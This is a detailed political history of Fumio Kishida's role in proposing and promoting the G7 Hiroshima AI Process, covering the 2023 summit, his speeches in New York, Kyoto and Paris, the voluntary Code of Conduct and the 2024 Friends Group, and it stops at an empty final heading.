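# Fumio Kishida's advocacy for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process

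## How Kishida came to propose the process, April to May 2023

The Hiroshima AI Process is the Group of Seven's (G7) work on shared rules for advanced artificial intelligence. Fumio Kishida, then prime minister of Japan, proposed it, and the G7 leaders agreed to it at the summit he hosted in Hiroshima in May 2023. By the end of that year, the G7 had issued Guiding Principles for those who develop and use AI, a voluntary Code of Conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced systems, and a Comprehensive Policy Framework that combines the two with related work. According to Government of Japan (2024), the framework came seven months after the launch. A Friends Group of supporting countries followed in May 2024.

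Kishida was prime minister from 4 October 2021 to 1 October 2024. He led the Liberal Democratic Party, had earlier been foreign minister, and represented Hiroshima's first district in parliament. His standing on AI in 2023 came more from Japan's turn to chair the G7 than from any record in technology policy.

The G7 brings together the leaders of France, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Italy and Canada, with the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission. They exchange views freely and publish the results in a document, according to Hiroshima Prefecture's record of the summit, but cannot pass laws together. The presidency rotates each year in the order just given, and the country that holds it sets the agenda. As host in 2023, Kishida chose the city and invited the leaders of eight other countries and the heads of seven international organisations.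 His government also hosted preparatory meetings, including 15 ministerial meetings in different cities, according to *Japan's priority policies and perspectives for G7 Hiroshima Summit* (Shikata, 2023), a briefing by Kishida's spokesman. The two themes that the foreign ministry set out for the summit in April were defending an international order based on the rule of law and building closer ties with the "Global South", and did not include AI, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023).

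AI rose up the agenda because of ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released as a prototype in November 2022. The chatbot had 100 million users in less than three months, the South China Morning Post reported. Governments thought it might raise productivity, but worried about privacy, copyright and false information. In March 2023, Kazuma Nakatani, an opposition member of parliament, used ChatGPT to question Kishida there about a Covid-19 bill and to draft the answer Kishida could be expected to give. Nakatani then told him that ChatGPT's answer was more sincere than his, and Kishida retorted that his own was more specific (Sim, 2023, *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima*).

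### A call for rules in April

On 10 April Kishida met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in Tokyo. Seiji Kihara, the deputy chief cabinet secretary, also attended. In a newsletter to supporters, *せいじ便り 94号* (2023), Kihara wrote that they met because the government thought it important to hear from a developer directly, and that Kishida was the first G7 leader to do so.

Nine days later, on 19 April, Kishida told executives of regional newspapers that "international rules need to be created" and that the G7 leaders would discuss ChatGPT in Hiroshima. Reuters (2023) reported both remarks, citing Kyodo, a Japanese news agency. Others had already called for rules. That same week, European Union lawmakers had urged world leaders to hold a summit on how to control advanced AI, and the week before, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader in the US Senate, had announced an effort to write US rules.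 Kishida had the advantage of already being due to chair a summit a month later.

Later in April, Kishida said that Japan supported the development of industrial uses for generative AI, which produces text or images, according to The Daily Star's *Japan supports industrial use of AI*. Sim counted at least six members of his cabinet who had publicly promoted ChatGPT as a way to raise productivity, and contrasted this enthusiasm with the mood in Europe, where Italy had imposed a temporary ban and the EU was moving towards tighter regulation.

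The G7's digital and technology ministers met in Takasaki, north-west of Tokyo, on 29 and 30 April. Three Japanese ministers shared the chair: Taro Kono (digital transformation), Takeaki Matsumoto (communications) and Yasutoshi Nishimura (economy and trade). The agenda covered topics from submarine cables to digital competition, but discussion of ChatGPT dominated the meeting. Asia News Network (2023) reported that, according to a source who attended, every minister had spoken about AI.

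In their closing *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), the G7 ministers planned "future G7 discussions on generative AI" and listed five possible subjects. They wanted help from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, which could analyse the effects of policy, and from the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that could run practical projects. They also endorsed an action plan to make different countries' tools for trustworthy AI work together. So two weeks before Kishida used the phrase "Hiroshima AI Process", the ministers had agreed on most of its contents, but not on a name or deadline.

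The ministers' declaration of April 2023 traced some of the groundwork to 2016, when the G7, also under Japan's presidency, began a discussion of AI principles that helped lead to the OECD's AI Principles in 2019. In 2020 the G7 supported the launch of GPAI. Sanae Takaichi says she was the minister who put AI principles before her G7 colleagues in 2016. She gives this account in *広島 AI プロセス・フレンズグループ第２回対面会合 高市総理メッセージ* (2026), a message she sent as prime minister, which presents the Hiroshima process as a continuation of that work. Takaichi has an obvious interest in a history that begins with her own initiative, but the 2023 declaration supports her on the sequence of events.

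### The AI Strategy Council and the name

In the second week of May, Kishida worked on a domestic counterpart. On 9 May he invited six people in their 30s and 40s who worked on AI to his office and told them he would set up a strategy council of experts and officials. He said the big question was whether the government could keep up with the field. One of the six, Fumiko Kudo, who headed an organisation affiliated with the World Economic Forum, asked for international rules on the practical use of AI, according to Jiji Press' *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023). Sim reported that Takahiro Anno, an AI expert, demonstrated the risks to Kishida that day by speaking to him in Kishida's own voice, using a deepfake program that had needed two hours of training.

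The AI Strategy Council, led by University of Tokyo professor Yutaka Matsuo, first met on 11 May. Kishida told the members that "AI is a global topic" and that Japan had to lead on it as G7 president (The Japan Times, 2023). In Kyodo's translation of his remarks, carried by Nordot, he said Japan should "exercise leadership in promoting common understanding and establishing rules".

The council was partly a reorganisation of an existing body, and a working-level team from the ministries already supported it. Kishida put that team under his special adviser, Hideki Murai, and the government intended to use the results in drafting international rules as well as domestic strategy, according to *Government's first AI Strategy Council meeting* (2023), an article translated by the Japan Science and Technology Agency. The article describes Japan as behind other countries in developing, applying and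 making rules for generative AI. Kishida told officials to speed up so that AI would appear in the government's economic guidelines in June, according to Jiji Press' *AI戦略会議が初会合 岸田首相「可能性とリスクに対応」*.

Four days later, on Monday 15 May, Kishida announced the process under the name "Hiroshima AI Process" in an interview with Japanese media. The leaders would launch it by consensus, and it would set international norms for the flow of information connected with generative AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *G7 "Need for AI Regulation... Discussing Hiroshima Process, Reporting Results This Year*. The summit was to open that Friday.

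Neither The Asia Business Daily nor Sim gives a reason for the name, but Hiroshima was the summit city. The leaders also used its name for several other documents that weekend, including a "Hiroshima Vision" on nuclear disarmament, another on access to medicines in health emergencies, and a "Hiroshima Action Statement" on food. Kishida had chosen the city for reasons unrelated to AI. He told the US president, Joe Biden, in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released, that he would hold the summit there. He had campaigned for a world without nuclear weapons as a member of parliament from Hiroshima, and Jiji Press' *G7サミット、広島で開催へ 岸田首相決定、バイデン氏支持* (2022) describes the decision as a response to local hopes of carrying that message abroad. Kihara likewise wrote that the main aim was for leaders to see the reality of the atomic bombing.

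### What the leaders agreed

AI came up at the first session, a working lunch on Friday 19 May. According to Swift's *G7 leaders confirm need for governance of generative AI technology*, which draws on the official summary, the leaders agreed that ministers should discuss generative AI as the "Hiroshima AI process" and report results by the end of the year. Kishida's own recorded contribution at the lunch was about data. He asked for cooperation on secure cross-border data flows, a long-standing Japanese project called "Data Free Flow with Trust", and pledged money towards it, according to Gulf News.

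The formal mandate followed on Saturday 20 May, in the leaders' communiqué. It takes up two sentences in paragraph 38, between a paragraph on education and one on data flows, in the text held by "The World and Japan" Database (2023). Beside the ministers' text of three weeks earlier, it looks like this:

| | Digital ministers, 30 April | Leaders, 20 May |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | take stock of generative AI "in the near term" | take stock "immediately" |
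| Form | future G7 discussions | the Hiroshima AI process, through a G7 working group |
| Possible subjects | governance; intellectual property, including copyright; transparency; disinformation, including foreign manipulation; responsible use | the same five |
| Outside bodies | OECD for analysis, GPAI for practical projects | the same two, now also partners in the process |
| Deadline | none | the end of 2023 |

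The two documents word the subjects so similarly that officials almost certainly copied the wording from one to the other. The leaders added a name, a working group, a date and their own authority. Their authority matters because an instruction from heads of government that sets a date is harder to ignore than a plan by digital ministers to hold more talks.

Even so, the mandate was more modest than the international rules Kishida had called for. The leaders tasked ministers with "discussions on generative AI" and listed subjects that these "could include". In the same paragraph, they accepted that members might take different approaches to trustworthy AI and use different policy instruments. They did not ask for principles, a treaty or a code of conduct, although the G7 published a code of conduct five months later.

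The deadline was also ambiguous. The communiqué tasks ministers "to establish" the process "for discussions on generative AI by the end of this year", and the date could apply to either establishing the process or holding the discussions. Someone who read only the communiqué could reasonably have expected no more than a first meeting by the end of the year. Kihara told his supporters that the leaders had agreed to create the process within the year, and the Japan Times (2023) similarly expected the G7 to start it "later this year". The summary of Friday's lunch is clearer, saying that the leaders wanted results reported by December.

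The mandate would have surprised few people outside the G7. RTÉ's report on the communiqué, *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards for AI*, noted that Altman had told a US Senate panel that week that government intervention would be "critical" to reduce the risks of increasingly powerful models, and that members of the European Parliament had taken a first step that month towards EU-wide regulation of ChatGPT and similar systems.

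Kishida said in Kyoto in October 2023, "I proposed the creation of the Hiroshima AI Process," and added that the leaders had agreed to it (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Internet Governance Forum 2023*, 2023). Press reports of 15 May support his claim to have proposed it, since he announced the process by name before the leaders met. He had also promised on 19 April, ten days before the digital ministers met in Takasaki, that the leaders would discuss ChatGPT. But the content was not his alone, because the ministers' text included the subjects and the two outside bodies. A declaration among seven governments and the EU usually takes longer than ten days to negotiate, so officials were probably working on it before he spoke to the newspaper executives.

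Kihara and Kishida gave similar reasons for the proposal. Kihara said that AI needs international rules because it crosses borders, and that Japan would lead the discussion. Kishida said a year later, in his *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event* (2024), that there was an urgent need for international governance to reduce the risks of AI and make the most of its opportunities.

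### The closing press conference

Kishida closed the summit on 21 May with a press conference in the Hiroshima Peace Memorial Park. His opening statement, published in *Press Conference by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio* (2023), runs to about 2,000 words in English translation and does not discuss AI. Nearly half of it is about the bombing of the city and nuclear disarmament. He then turned to Ukraine, whose president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had flown in the day before, and after that to the food crisis, climate, health, economic security, China and North Korea. He also mentioned a platform against economic coercion and Japan's contribution to a fund for health technology. The Japan Times Alpha report on the event also led with nuclear weapons and Ukraine.

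The omission shows that AI ranked low among the results Kishida chose to present that day. When he listed the occasions on which Japan would continue the summit's work, he named the G20 summit in New Delhi, a UN summit on development goals and a meeting with South-East Asian leaders, but gave no date for AI. The omission is not evidence that he had lost interest, since he had the war and nuclear weapons to discuss and the AI working group had not yet met.

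## Speeches in New York and Kyoto and the code of conduct, September to December 2023

Over the summer of 2023 the OECD compiled a report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, and on 7 September the G7's digital ministers met online to approve it. In their statement (G7, 2023), they promised guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. They aimed to add a wider framework by the end of the year, with principles for everyone who builds or uses AI. They also listed ten possible principles for developers, from safety measures before release to watermarks on AI-generated content. The ministers had therefore set the timetable and outlined most of the text before Kishida spoke about the process in New York and Kyoto.

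### One sentence in New York

Kishida addressed the UN General Assembly on 19 September on the theme of "human dignity", and named four areas in which countries should cooperate to protect it. On digitalisation, he said that digital technology benefits everybody but can violate privacy and human rights, so the world needs international rules compatible with human dignity. He said the G7 had launched the Hiroshima AI Process for this reason. *Address by Prime Minister Kishida at the Seventy-Eighth Session* (2023) contains no other sentence about AI.

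Kishida spent seven paragraphs on nuclear disarmament, which he called his "lifelong mission". He pledged 3 billion yen for research posts on the subject at foreign institutes and called on the leaders of nuclear-weapon states to take concrete action. He had just co-hosted a meeting on a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for weapons.

The difference in length is fairly weak evidence of his priorities, because these addresses cover many subjects, most in a paragraph or less. He also asked for nothing on AI, which is stronger evidence. He offered no money, set no deadline, and did not invite the other UN members to join the process or comment on it. In his diplomacy in September 2023, he used AI as an example of human-centred cooperation, whereas he wanted other leaders to act on disarmament.

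### The Kyoto keynote

Three weeks later, on 9 October, Kishida did ask for comments, at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN discussion meeting that Japan was hosting for the first time. More than 6,000 people attended in person. The government had planned for this date for months. *Japan's plan for the G7 AI Hiroshima Process*, a note by the consultancy Access Partnership, gives 9 October as the day Japan meant to consult academia, industry and countries outside the G7.

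In the text published by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, Kishida began by comparing generative AI to the internet. He said the internet had connected people across time and space and helped democracy and the economy develop, and that AI was "about to change human history". His account of the internet was selective because it left out disinformation, cyberattacks and cybercrime. In his opening remarks to the same forum that morning, which the office also published, he had said the internet had made all three worse.

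The next speaker was Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who runs the news site Rappler. She said that social media was people's first contact with AI and that lies spread on it faster than facts, according to the transcript in the Internet Governance Forum's *Opening Session* (2023). Her account of the internet's history is a reason to regulate AI early, whereas Kishida's is mostly a reason to be hopeful about it.

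Before mentioning any risks, Kishida described what AI could do, such as speeding up drug discovery and making offices more efficient, and announced domestic spending to support it. He did not give a sum, but said the government would compile an economic package by the end of October. It would support computing services and foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. It would also help small and medium-sized companies adopt AI and support its use in medicine.

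The risks he did mention were sophisticated fake images and disinformation that disrupts society. To counter them, he proposed originator verification, technologies that can "prove and confirm the originator of the information". A publisher attaches proof of identity to its own material, and readers can distrust whatever lacks it. A watermark, by contrast, marks content as AI-generated, so it helps only if the maker of the fake used a system that adds one. Originator verification cannot stop a verified publisher from being wrong, and it does little for readers who never check.

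Japanese industry already had a project of this kind. According to Digital Watch's *Opening Session* (2023), a machine-generated summary, Jun Murai, a Keio University professor who spoke on the panel that morning, described "originator profile", which aims to identify who is behind information on the web. Kishida did not name the project, but his example matches it closely.

Kishida called for "the wisdom of mankind to balance between promotion and regulation", but did not say where the balance lay or whether any rules would be binding. The vagueness was probably useful, because he needed a formula that the United States, Japan and the EU could all accept. The United States and Japan took a more hands-off approach than the EU, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post that month.

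Finally, Kishida said that because generative AI crosses borders and affects people everywhere, the G7 would use the forum to gather views from governments, academia, civil society and companies. By listening to people from outside the G7, he said, "we will lead the creation of international rules" that would benefit the whole world, including the Global South. Under this plan, countries outside the G7 would offer opinions, but the G7 would still write the rules. Kishida left after the keynote speeches, before the panel began, while Junji Suzuki, the communications minister, stayed to listen.

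Kishida did not mention job losses, copyright, biased systems, privacy (which he had raised in New York), weapons, AI-assisted cyberattacks or the possibility that people could lose control of AI. He presented fake images and disinformation as examples and did not claim the list was complete. Ulrik Knudsen, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, raised privacy, jobs and copyright at the same event, and said that some people "even talk about existential threats".

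### What the G7 asked developers to do

On 30 October the G7 leaders welcomed the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct in the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), and called on developers to commit to applying the code. The two documents have almost the same eleven headings. The principles are short, and the code adds detail on how to carry them out. Four of the actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* give a sense of it:

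- Developers should test a system at several points, including before release, and should use independent outsiders as well as their own staff. One method is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system do something harmful. Among the dangers to consider are help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models.
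- With every significant new release, they should publish a report on the system's abilities and limits, the evaluations they carried out and the results of the red-teaming.
- They should protect the model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. This means secure storage, limited access and a programme to detect threats from insiders.
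- Where it is technically feasible, they should use watermarks or similar techniques so that users can recognise AI-generated content, and should try to offer tools for checking whether their own system made a particular item.

The remaining seven actions include monitoring for misuse after release, sharing information about incidents, contributing to technical standards, and prioritizing AI that helps with problems such as climate change and global health. The list of dangers to test for is far broader than anything Kishida had mentioned in Kyoto.

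The code is only loosely a set of "international rules", the term Kishida had used in Kyoto. The G7 describes it as "voluntary guidance", and it has no legal force and no penalties. Many of its requests include qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "where feasible", and each country may apply it in its own way. It is also partly a stopgap, since developers are to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The G7 also promised to work on monitoring tools, which later led to the Reporting Framework.

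### How far the Kyoto consultation changed the texts

Suzuki closed the Kyoto session by promising that the government would "aim to reflect" the panel's opinions in the process. Only three weeks remained before the code was published, and a draft already existed. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, referred on stage to watermarking in "the draft Hiroshima code of conduct". Ten of the final code's eleven headings had already appeared, in rougher form, in the ministers' list of 7 September.

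The October draft survives as the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023). Beside the final text, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, it has the same eleven principles in the same order. Most of the edits are small, but a few matter:

| Subject | October draft | Final principles, 30 October |
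|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and similar tools | develop and deploy them | the same, "where technically feasible" |
| Training data | "controls and audits"; developers should commit to safeguards for personal data and copyrighted material | "measures and protections"; encouragement to manage data quality and reduce bias |
| Systems that developers should not build or deploy | includes those that "violate human rights" | drops that phrase, but keeps those that pose substantial risks to human rights |
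| Sharing information | security risks, dangerous capabilities, attempts to get round safeguards | the same, plus evaluation reports |

The first three edits loosened the text, although the code separately encourages safeguards for privacy and copyright. The panellists in Kyoto had mostly asked for additions. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the UN's telecommunications agency, wanted the principles and code to cover universal internet access, perhaps with company commitments on skills and the gender gap. Luciano Mazza of Brazil's foreign ministry wanted developers to adapt the training of their models to local circumstances. The final texts contain no commitment on internet access, the gender gap or local adaptation. The code has a longer passage on digital literacy than the draft principles, which partly matches the request on skills. The new qualifier on watermarks fits Clegg's warning that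 detecting AI-generated content involved "very, very difficult technical detail", but other companies could easily have made the same point elsewhere.

Kyoto may have influenced the G7 texts in two other ways. The leaders' statement of 30 October mentions closing digital divides and achieving digital inclusion. The ministers had not used either phrase in September, but both ideas appear in the forum's official summary, *IGF 2023 High Level Session V on Artificial Intelligence* (Internet Governance Forum, 2023). The code also encourages self-assessment by developers, which Murai had recommended on stage and which is not in the draft principles. These ideas are common in this kind of diplomacy, though, and neither document attributes them to Kyoto.

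The European Commission also consulted on the draft discussed in Kyoto, opening a survey on 13 October (*International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, 2023). The survey was meant to help define the EU's position within the G7, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on international AI guidelines*. The campaign group Connected by Data used it to propose a twelfth principle, on involving affected communities in the oversight of AI, which the G7 did not adopt (Davies, *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*). An edit that looks like a response to outside comments could have come from the survey, from Kyoto or from the negotiators themselves.

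The Kyoto session won the process some public goodwill from officials of Brazil, Indonesia and Singapore, but there is no evidence that it changed a principle. The Japanese government has not claimed that it did. *Results of the Internet Governance Forum Kyoto 2023* (2023), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reported that panellists, including some from outside the G7, had expressed support for the process, and listed no changes to the texts. One Japanese participant called the forum "a platform for dialogue, not decision-making", according to the ministry's *The outline of the results of Internet Governance Forum KYOTO 2023*.

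### The British summit in November

On 2 November Kishida joined the UK's AI Safety Summit by video from his office in Tokyo, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The British government had called the meeting at Bletchley Park to discuss how to manage the risks of the latest AI systems. Kishida promoted the G7's work, referring to the leaders' statement of 30 October and announcing that a Comprehensive Policy Framework and a work plan would follow by the end of the year, The Japan Times reported. The G7 leaders had ordered both three days earlier. In a note, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan and the communications ministry described his appearance as part of Japan's outreach.

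A personal blog, *Weak in Leading AI Regulation* (2023), quotes Kishida as saying that the process would "make a common ground for making global AI rules". A blog is a weak source for his exact words, but the quote is consistent with what he had said in Kyoto. The blogger argued that Europe and the United States were concentrating on regulation, while Japan saw AI mainly as a source of growth and would neglect human rights. This criticism fits the Kyoto speech, which announced spending before it discussed risks. The contrast with the United States is less convincing, since Reuters had described both countries as taking a hands-off approach.

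### The December framework

The digital ministers met online again on 1 December, with Suzuki in the chair, and endorsed the Comprehensive Policy Framework. The framework has four parts: the OECD's report, the Guiding Principles, the Code of Conduct and a set of cooperative projects (G7, 2023). The projects were new, as was a version of the principles for all AI actors, meaning users and suppliers as well as developers.

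That version mostly repeats the October text. The ministers kept the eleven principles for developers, asked everyone else to apply them where relevant, and conceded that only developers could apply some elements. They added a twelfth principle, on responsible use, under which people and organisations should improve their digital literacy and share information about new risks. For a school or hospital that only uses a chatbot, this is the main addition.

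The ministers also agreed a work plan for 2024, when Italy would hold the presidency. They would seek support from more governments, urge more developers to commit to the code, and set up a website listing those that had.

The leaders endorsed the framework and the work plan on 6 December, at the online summit that Kishida had announced in Kyoto. They had issued the principles and code for developers more than five weeks earlier, although The Japan Times had understood from his speech that they would formulate them at this summit. The *Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders Statement* (2023) was a long document covering Ukraine, the Middle East, China and many other subjects, with only a short item on AI. In it, the leaders called the framework the "first successful international framework" of its kind. It was far too early to know whether developers would follow the code, so "successful" can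 only have meant that the G7 had agreed on it.

Kishida's promises in Kyoto compare with these results as follows:

| Promise on 9 October | His deadline | Result by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles and a code for developers of advanced AI | in preparation for the online summit in autumn | kept: the G7 issued both on 30 October |
| Principles for all AI actors | end of 2023 | kept: ministers endorsed them on 1 December, though eleven of the twelve repeat the developers' principles |
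| Taking in views from the Kyoto forum | none | unproven: the G7 edited the draft afterwards, but no edit can be traced to the session |
| International rules that benefit the whole world, including the Global South | none | partly kept: voluntary texts by the G7, with a plan to seek support elsewhere |
| An economic package that supports AI | end of October | a domestic measure, which the G7 texts do not cover |

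Kishida had recommended originator verification without promising anything, and it reached the framework. The October code calls only for labels that identify the service or model that created a piece of content. In December the ministers added that the cooperative projects should help to evaluate tools with which users can "identify the originators of contents", but they did not ask developers to adopt such tools. The quoted phrase is close to Kishida's wording in Kyoto, and Japanese officials may well have supplied both.

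## The Paris launch and Kishida's last speeches in office, 2024

Italy took over the G7 presidency in January 2024, so Kishida could no longer set the group's agenda. Efforts to win support outside the G7 had barely begun. In October 2023, G7 leaders had told their ministers to consult beyond the group, including in developing and emerging economies.

Japan also chaired the OECD's ministerial council meeting in Paris on 2 and 3 May 2024, for the first time in ten years and on the 60th anniversary of its membership, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the Meeting of the OECD Council at Ministerial Level* (2024). Yoichi Iida, a Japanese official, noted in his slides *Japan's AI Strategy* (2024) that Japan, as chair, hosted a side event on the Hiroshima process.

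Kishida was in political trouble when he left Tokyo. Newsday (2024) reported that on 30 April he acknowledged that a slush fund scandal had caused his party's heavy defeat in by-elections the previous weekend, but said he would not step down. Paris was the first stop on a six-day trip that also included Brazil and Paraguay.

### Two speeches in one morning

Kishida spoke about AI twice on 2 May, and press reports often merge the two speeches. The first was at the side event, which he attended from 10:55 for about 20 minutes, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD)* (2024). At 11:40 he gave the keynote at the meeting's opening ceremony, which lasted about ten minutes.

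Kishida launched the Friends Group at the side event and only referred back to it in the keynote, saying "I have just announced". But Jiji Press' *岸田首相、AIルールで国際枠組み OECD演説、東南アジア連携訴え* (2024), published 38 minutes after he began the keynote, presented everything as one "OECD speech". The Associated Press report in Fortune (2024) also mentions only "a speech" at the OECD. KrASIA's *Japan PM vows to lead international AI rules with new framework* (2024), a Nikkei Asia article based on the keynote, correctly puts the launch "earlier that day".

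The two speeches give different impressions of how much AI mattered to Kishida, since the side event was entirely about AI and the keynote treated it as one topic among many. The keynote, the first by a Japanese prime minister at this meeting since Shinzo Abe's in 2014, also covered the war in Ukraine, trade, economic security, climate, development aid and the OECD's expansion. *Keynote Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Opening Ceremony* (Kishida, 2024) has two short paragraphs on AI governance and elsewhere lists AI with self-driving cars and space as new industries that Japan was supporting. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's summary of the keynote includes a line on the Hiroshima process but omits the Friends Group.

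### The "dark side" argument

The side event opened with a video about the process. Kishida then spoke, beginning with the benefits of AI, as he had in Kyoto. He said it would help with problems such as healthcare and climate change "in a way that was unthinkable in the past". But he said people also had to "confront the dark side of AI", and gave disinformation as his example.

The phrase made headlines in English, but it is milder in the Japanese text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, where Kishida contrasted AI's "side of light" with its "shadow side". He returned to the image in his last sentence, hoping that everyone would prosper "under the light of AI".

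Kishida argued for the Friends Group on the grounds that AI has risks as well as benefits, so the world urgently needs international governance. He argued that because AI affects all of humanity, many countries need a common understanding of how to develop and use it, which seven governments and the EU cannot supply alone. He added that governance would not be enough without technical tools that reduce particular risks. Disinformation was the only danger he named, both as an example of AI's risks and as a reason for the technical work. The Code of Conduct he was promoting calls for developers to test for much more serious dangers, including help with biological weapons.

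In Kyoto, Kishida had promised that the G7 would lead the creation of "international rules", but in Paris he spoke of "international governance", a looser term that better fits a set of voluntary texts. The press did not report the change. The Associated Press described a framework for the "regulation and use" of generative AI, and Nikkei Asia reported a pledge to take the lead on global regulations.

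The Japanese and English versions of the speech also differ on what the process had done. In English, Kishida said it had "contributed to reducing specific risks related to generative AI". In Japanese, he said only that it had worked on reducing them. The Japanese claim is easier to defend, because the code was six months old and the G7 had not yet set up any way to monitor whether developers followed it. Kishida used stronger language in Japanese about the principles and code, describing them as duties that AI developers should observe, although both are voluntary. The official translation omits this description.

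### The 49 founding members

Kishida announced that 49 countries and regions had joined the Friends Group. He did not name any of them in his speech, as the Associated Press noted, but the foreign ministry published the full list with its account of the event. The list consists of the G7 countries, the EU and 41 others.

The members were mostly rich democracies. They included all 27 EU states and every OECD member except Israel and Switzerland, 36 of 38 in total. Only 12 countries belonged to neither the G7 nor the OECD. Five of those were EU members, and the other seven were Argentina, India, Laos, Serbia, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. *Shaping Global AI Governance*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes the group as consisting mainly of OECD members.

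The group's makeup makes its total of 49 members less impressive as evidence of global support. Kishida had promised in Kyoto that the process would benefit the Global South, but no African country was on the list. China was also absent. Officials from Brazil, Indonesia and Singapore had all praised the process in Kyoto, but of the three only Singapore joined at the launch. Still, the group was not simply the OECD, since it included India, the world's most populous country, and Laos, which is neither rich nor a democracy.

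Joining also required very little of a government. Kishida defined the group as "a voluntary framework of countries supporting the spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process", so a government could join without promising to pass a law, spend money or report on anything. A year later, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Supporters* (2025) still defined the group in almost the same words.

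### Responses from Cormann and Altman

Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, praised Japan's work on AI governance and promised that the OECD would continue to contribute. He said governments needed to implement both the Hiroshima process and the OECD's own AI Principles. Kishida had welcomed a revision of the Principles in his speech, and ministers adopted it at the meeting's closing ceremony. The new version deals with general-purpose and generative AI. In an OECD statement, Cormann called it "a blueprint for global interoperability on AI policy", meaning that different countries' policies could work together. The OECD had its own reasons to want the Hiroshima process to succeed, since the two sets of principles largely overlapped and Japan had promoted both.

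Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had met Kishida in Tokyo a year earlier, joined online. He said the principles and the code had an important role among the many AI governance initiatives. He thanked Kishida for his leadership and hoped the Friends Group would advance with participation from the Global South.

Altman's support was useful to Kishida because the code depends on companies choosing to follow it. Praising the code carried little risk for OpenAI, since it has no penalties. The foreign ministry's account includes no commitment by Altman to apply the code or to publish how OpenAI was applying it. Alejandro Encinas Nájera, a Mexican trade official, and Grace Fu, a Singaporean minister, said their countries were willing to take an active part in the group. The event was closer to a ceremony than a working meeting, with a video and five speakers in about 20 minutes.

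### What Kishida promised, and the missing details

GZERO Media's *Japan confronts the “dark side” of AI* said that "details are a bit lacking". David Boling, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told the outlet that Japan wanted to influence how countries regulate AI, but would try "to nudge countries, not judge countries". He thought the process would struggle to produce more than high-level principles "with limited value".

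The complaint is fair for some of what Kishida announced and unfair for the rest. His speech and the two ministries' accounts of it contain the following:

| Announcement | What they specified | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Friends Group | 49 named members, taking part voluntarily | members' duties, meetings, how to join |
| Implementing the principles and the code | the texts themselves, which the G7 had issued in 2023 | what a government should do to implement them, and by when |
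| A GPAI centre in Tokyo | support for experts' projects, such as technology demonstrations | opening date, budget, staff |
| Originator verification | support for using it in real-life situations, against disinformation | which technology, how much money |

Boling's description of "high-level principles" undersells the code, which includes specific measures for developers, such as outside testing before release and protection of model weights. But his point about nudging is accurate, and it applies even more to the Friends Group, because nobody in Paris told the 49 governments what to do. A member such as Lithuania or Laos could recommend the code to local companies, refer to it in national guidelines or lobby for it abroad, but few members had companies building the most advanced systems, which are the code's main target.

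The Tokyo centre was the most concrete of the promises, because anyone could later check whether it existed. Japan had taken part in GPAI, the intergovernmental body for practical AI projects, since its launch and had hosted its 2022 summit. Japan set up the centre as the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center, according to ITU-AJ's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025).

In Kyoto, Kishida had said that it would be effective to develop and spread originator verification technology. In Paris he went further and said that Japan would support its use, although the Japanese wording is slightly weaker, saying that Japan "plans to" do so. Iida's slides reduce Kishida's message to three points (the revised OECD principles, the Friends Group and the Tokyo centre), so at least one official saw originator verification as less central than these.

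### The Seoul message

On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU met online for the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the UK hosted as the successor to the Bletchley Park meeting. Kishida could not attend live and sent a video, according to *Prime Minister Kishida’s Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders’ Session* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2024).

The summits had become a possible rival to the Hiroshima process, since both dealt with advanced AI and asked the same companies for voluntary commitments. In *AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session, Video Message by KISHIDA Fumio*, Kishida (2024) called the two "complementary" and argued that international discussion of AI safety would encourage developers to implement the Hiroshima code. He also pointed out that every country represented at the session had already joined the Friends Group.

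Kishida was more specific about Japan's own measures than he had been in Paris. In February the government had opened an AI Safety Institute to work on evaluating the safety of AI systems. In April it had published business guidelines that drew on the Hiroshima results. The guidelines are a rare example of domestic action taken with the process in mind, although they do not show that businesses changed their conduct.

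The summit's declaration supported putting the Hiroshima process into operation and mentioned the Friends Group, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*. Kishida's government had secured a reference to its initiative in another forum's text less than three weeks after the Paris launch. But the leaders who agreed to the declaration all represented members of the Friends Group, so it added no new supporters.

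### "I launched" and "the G7 launched"

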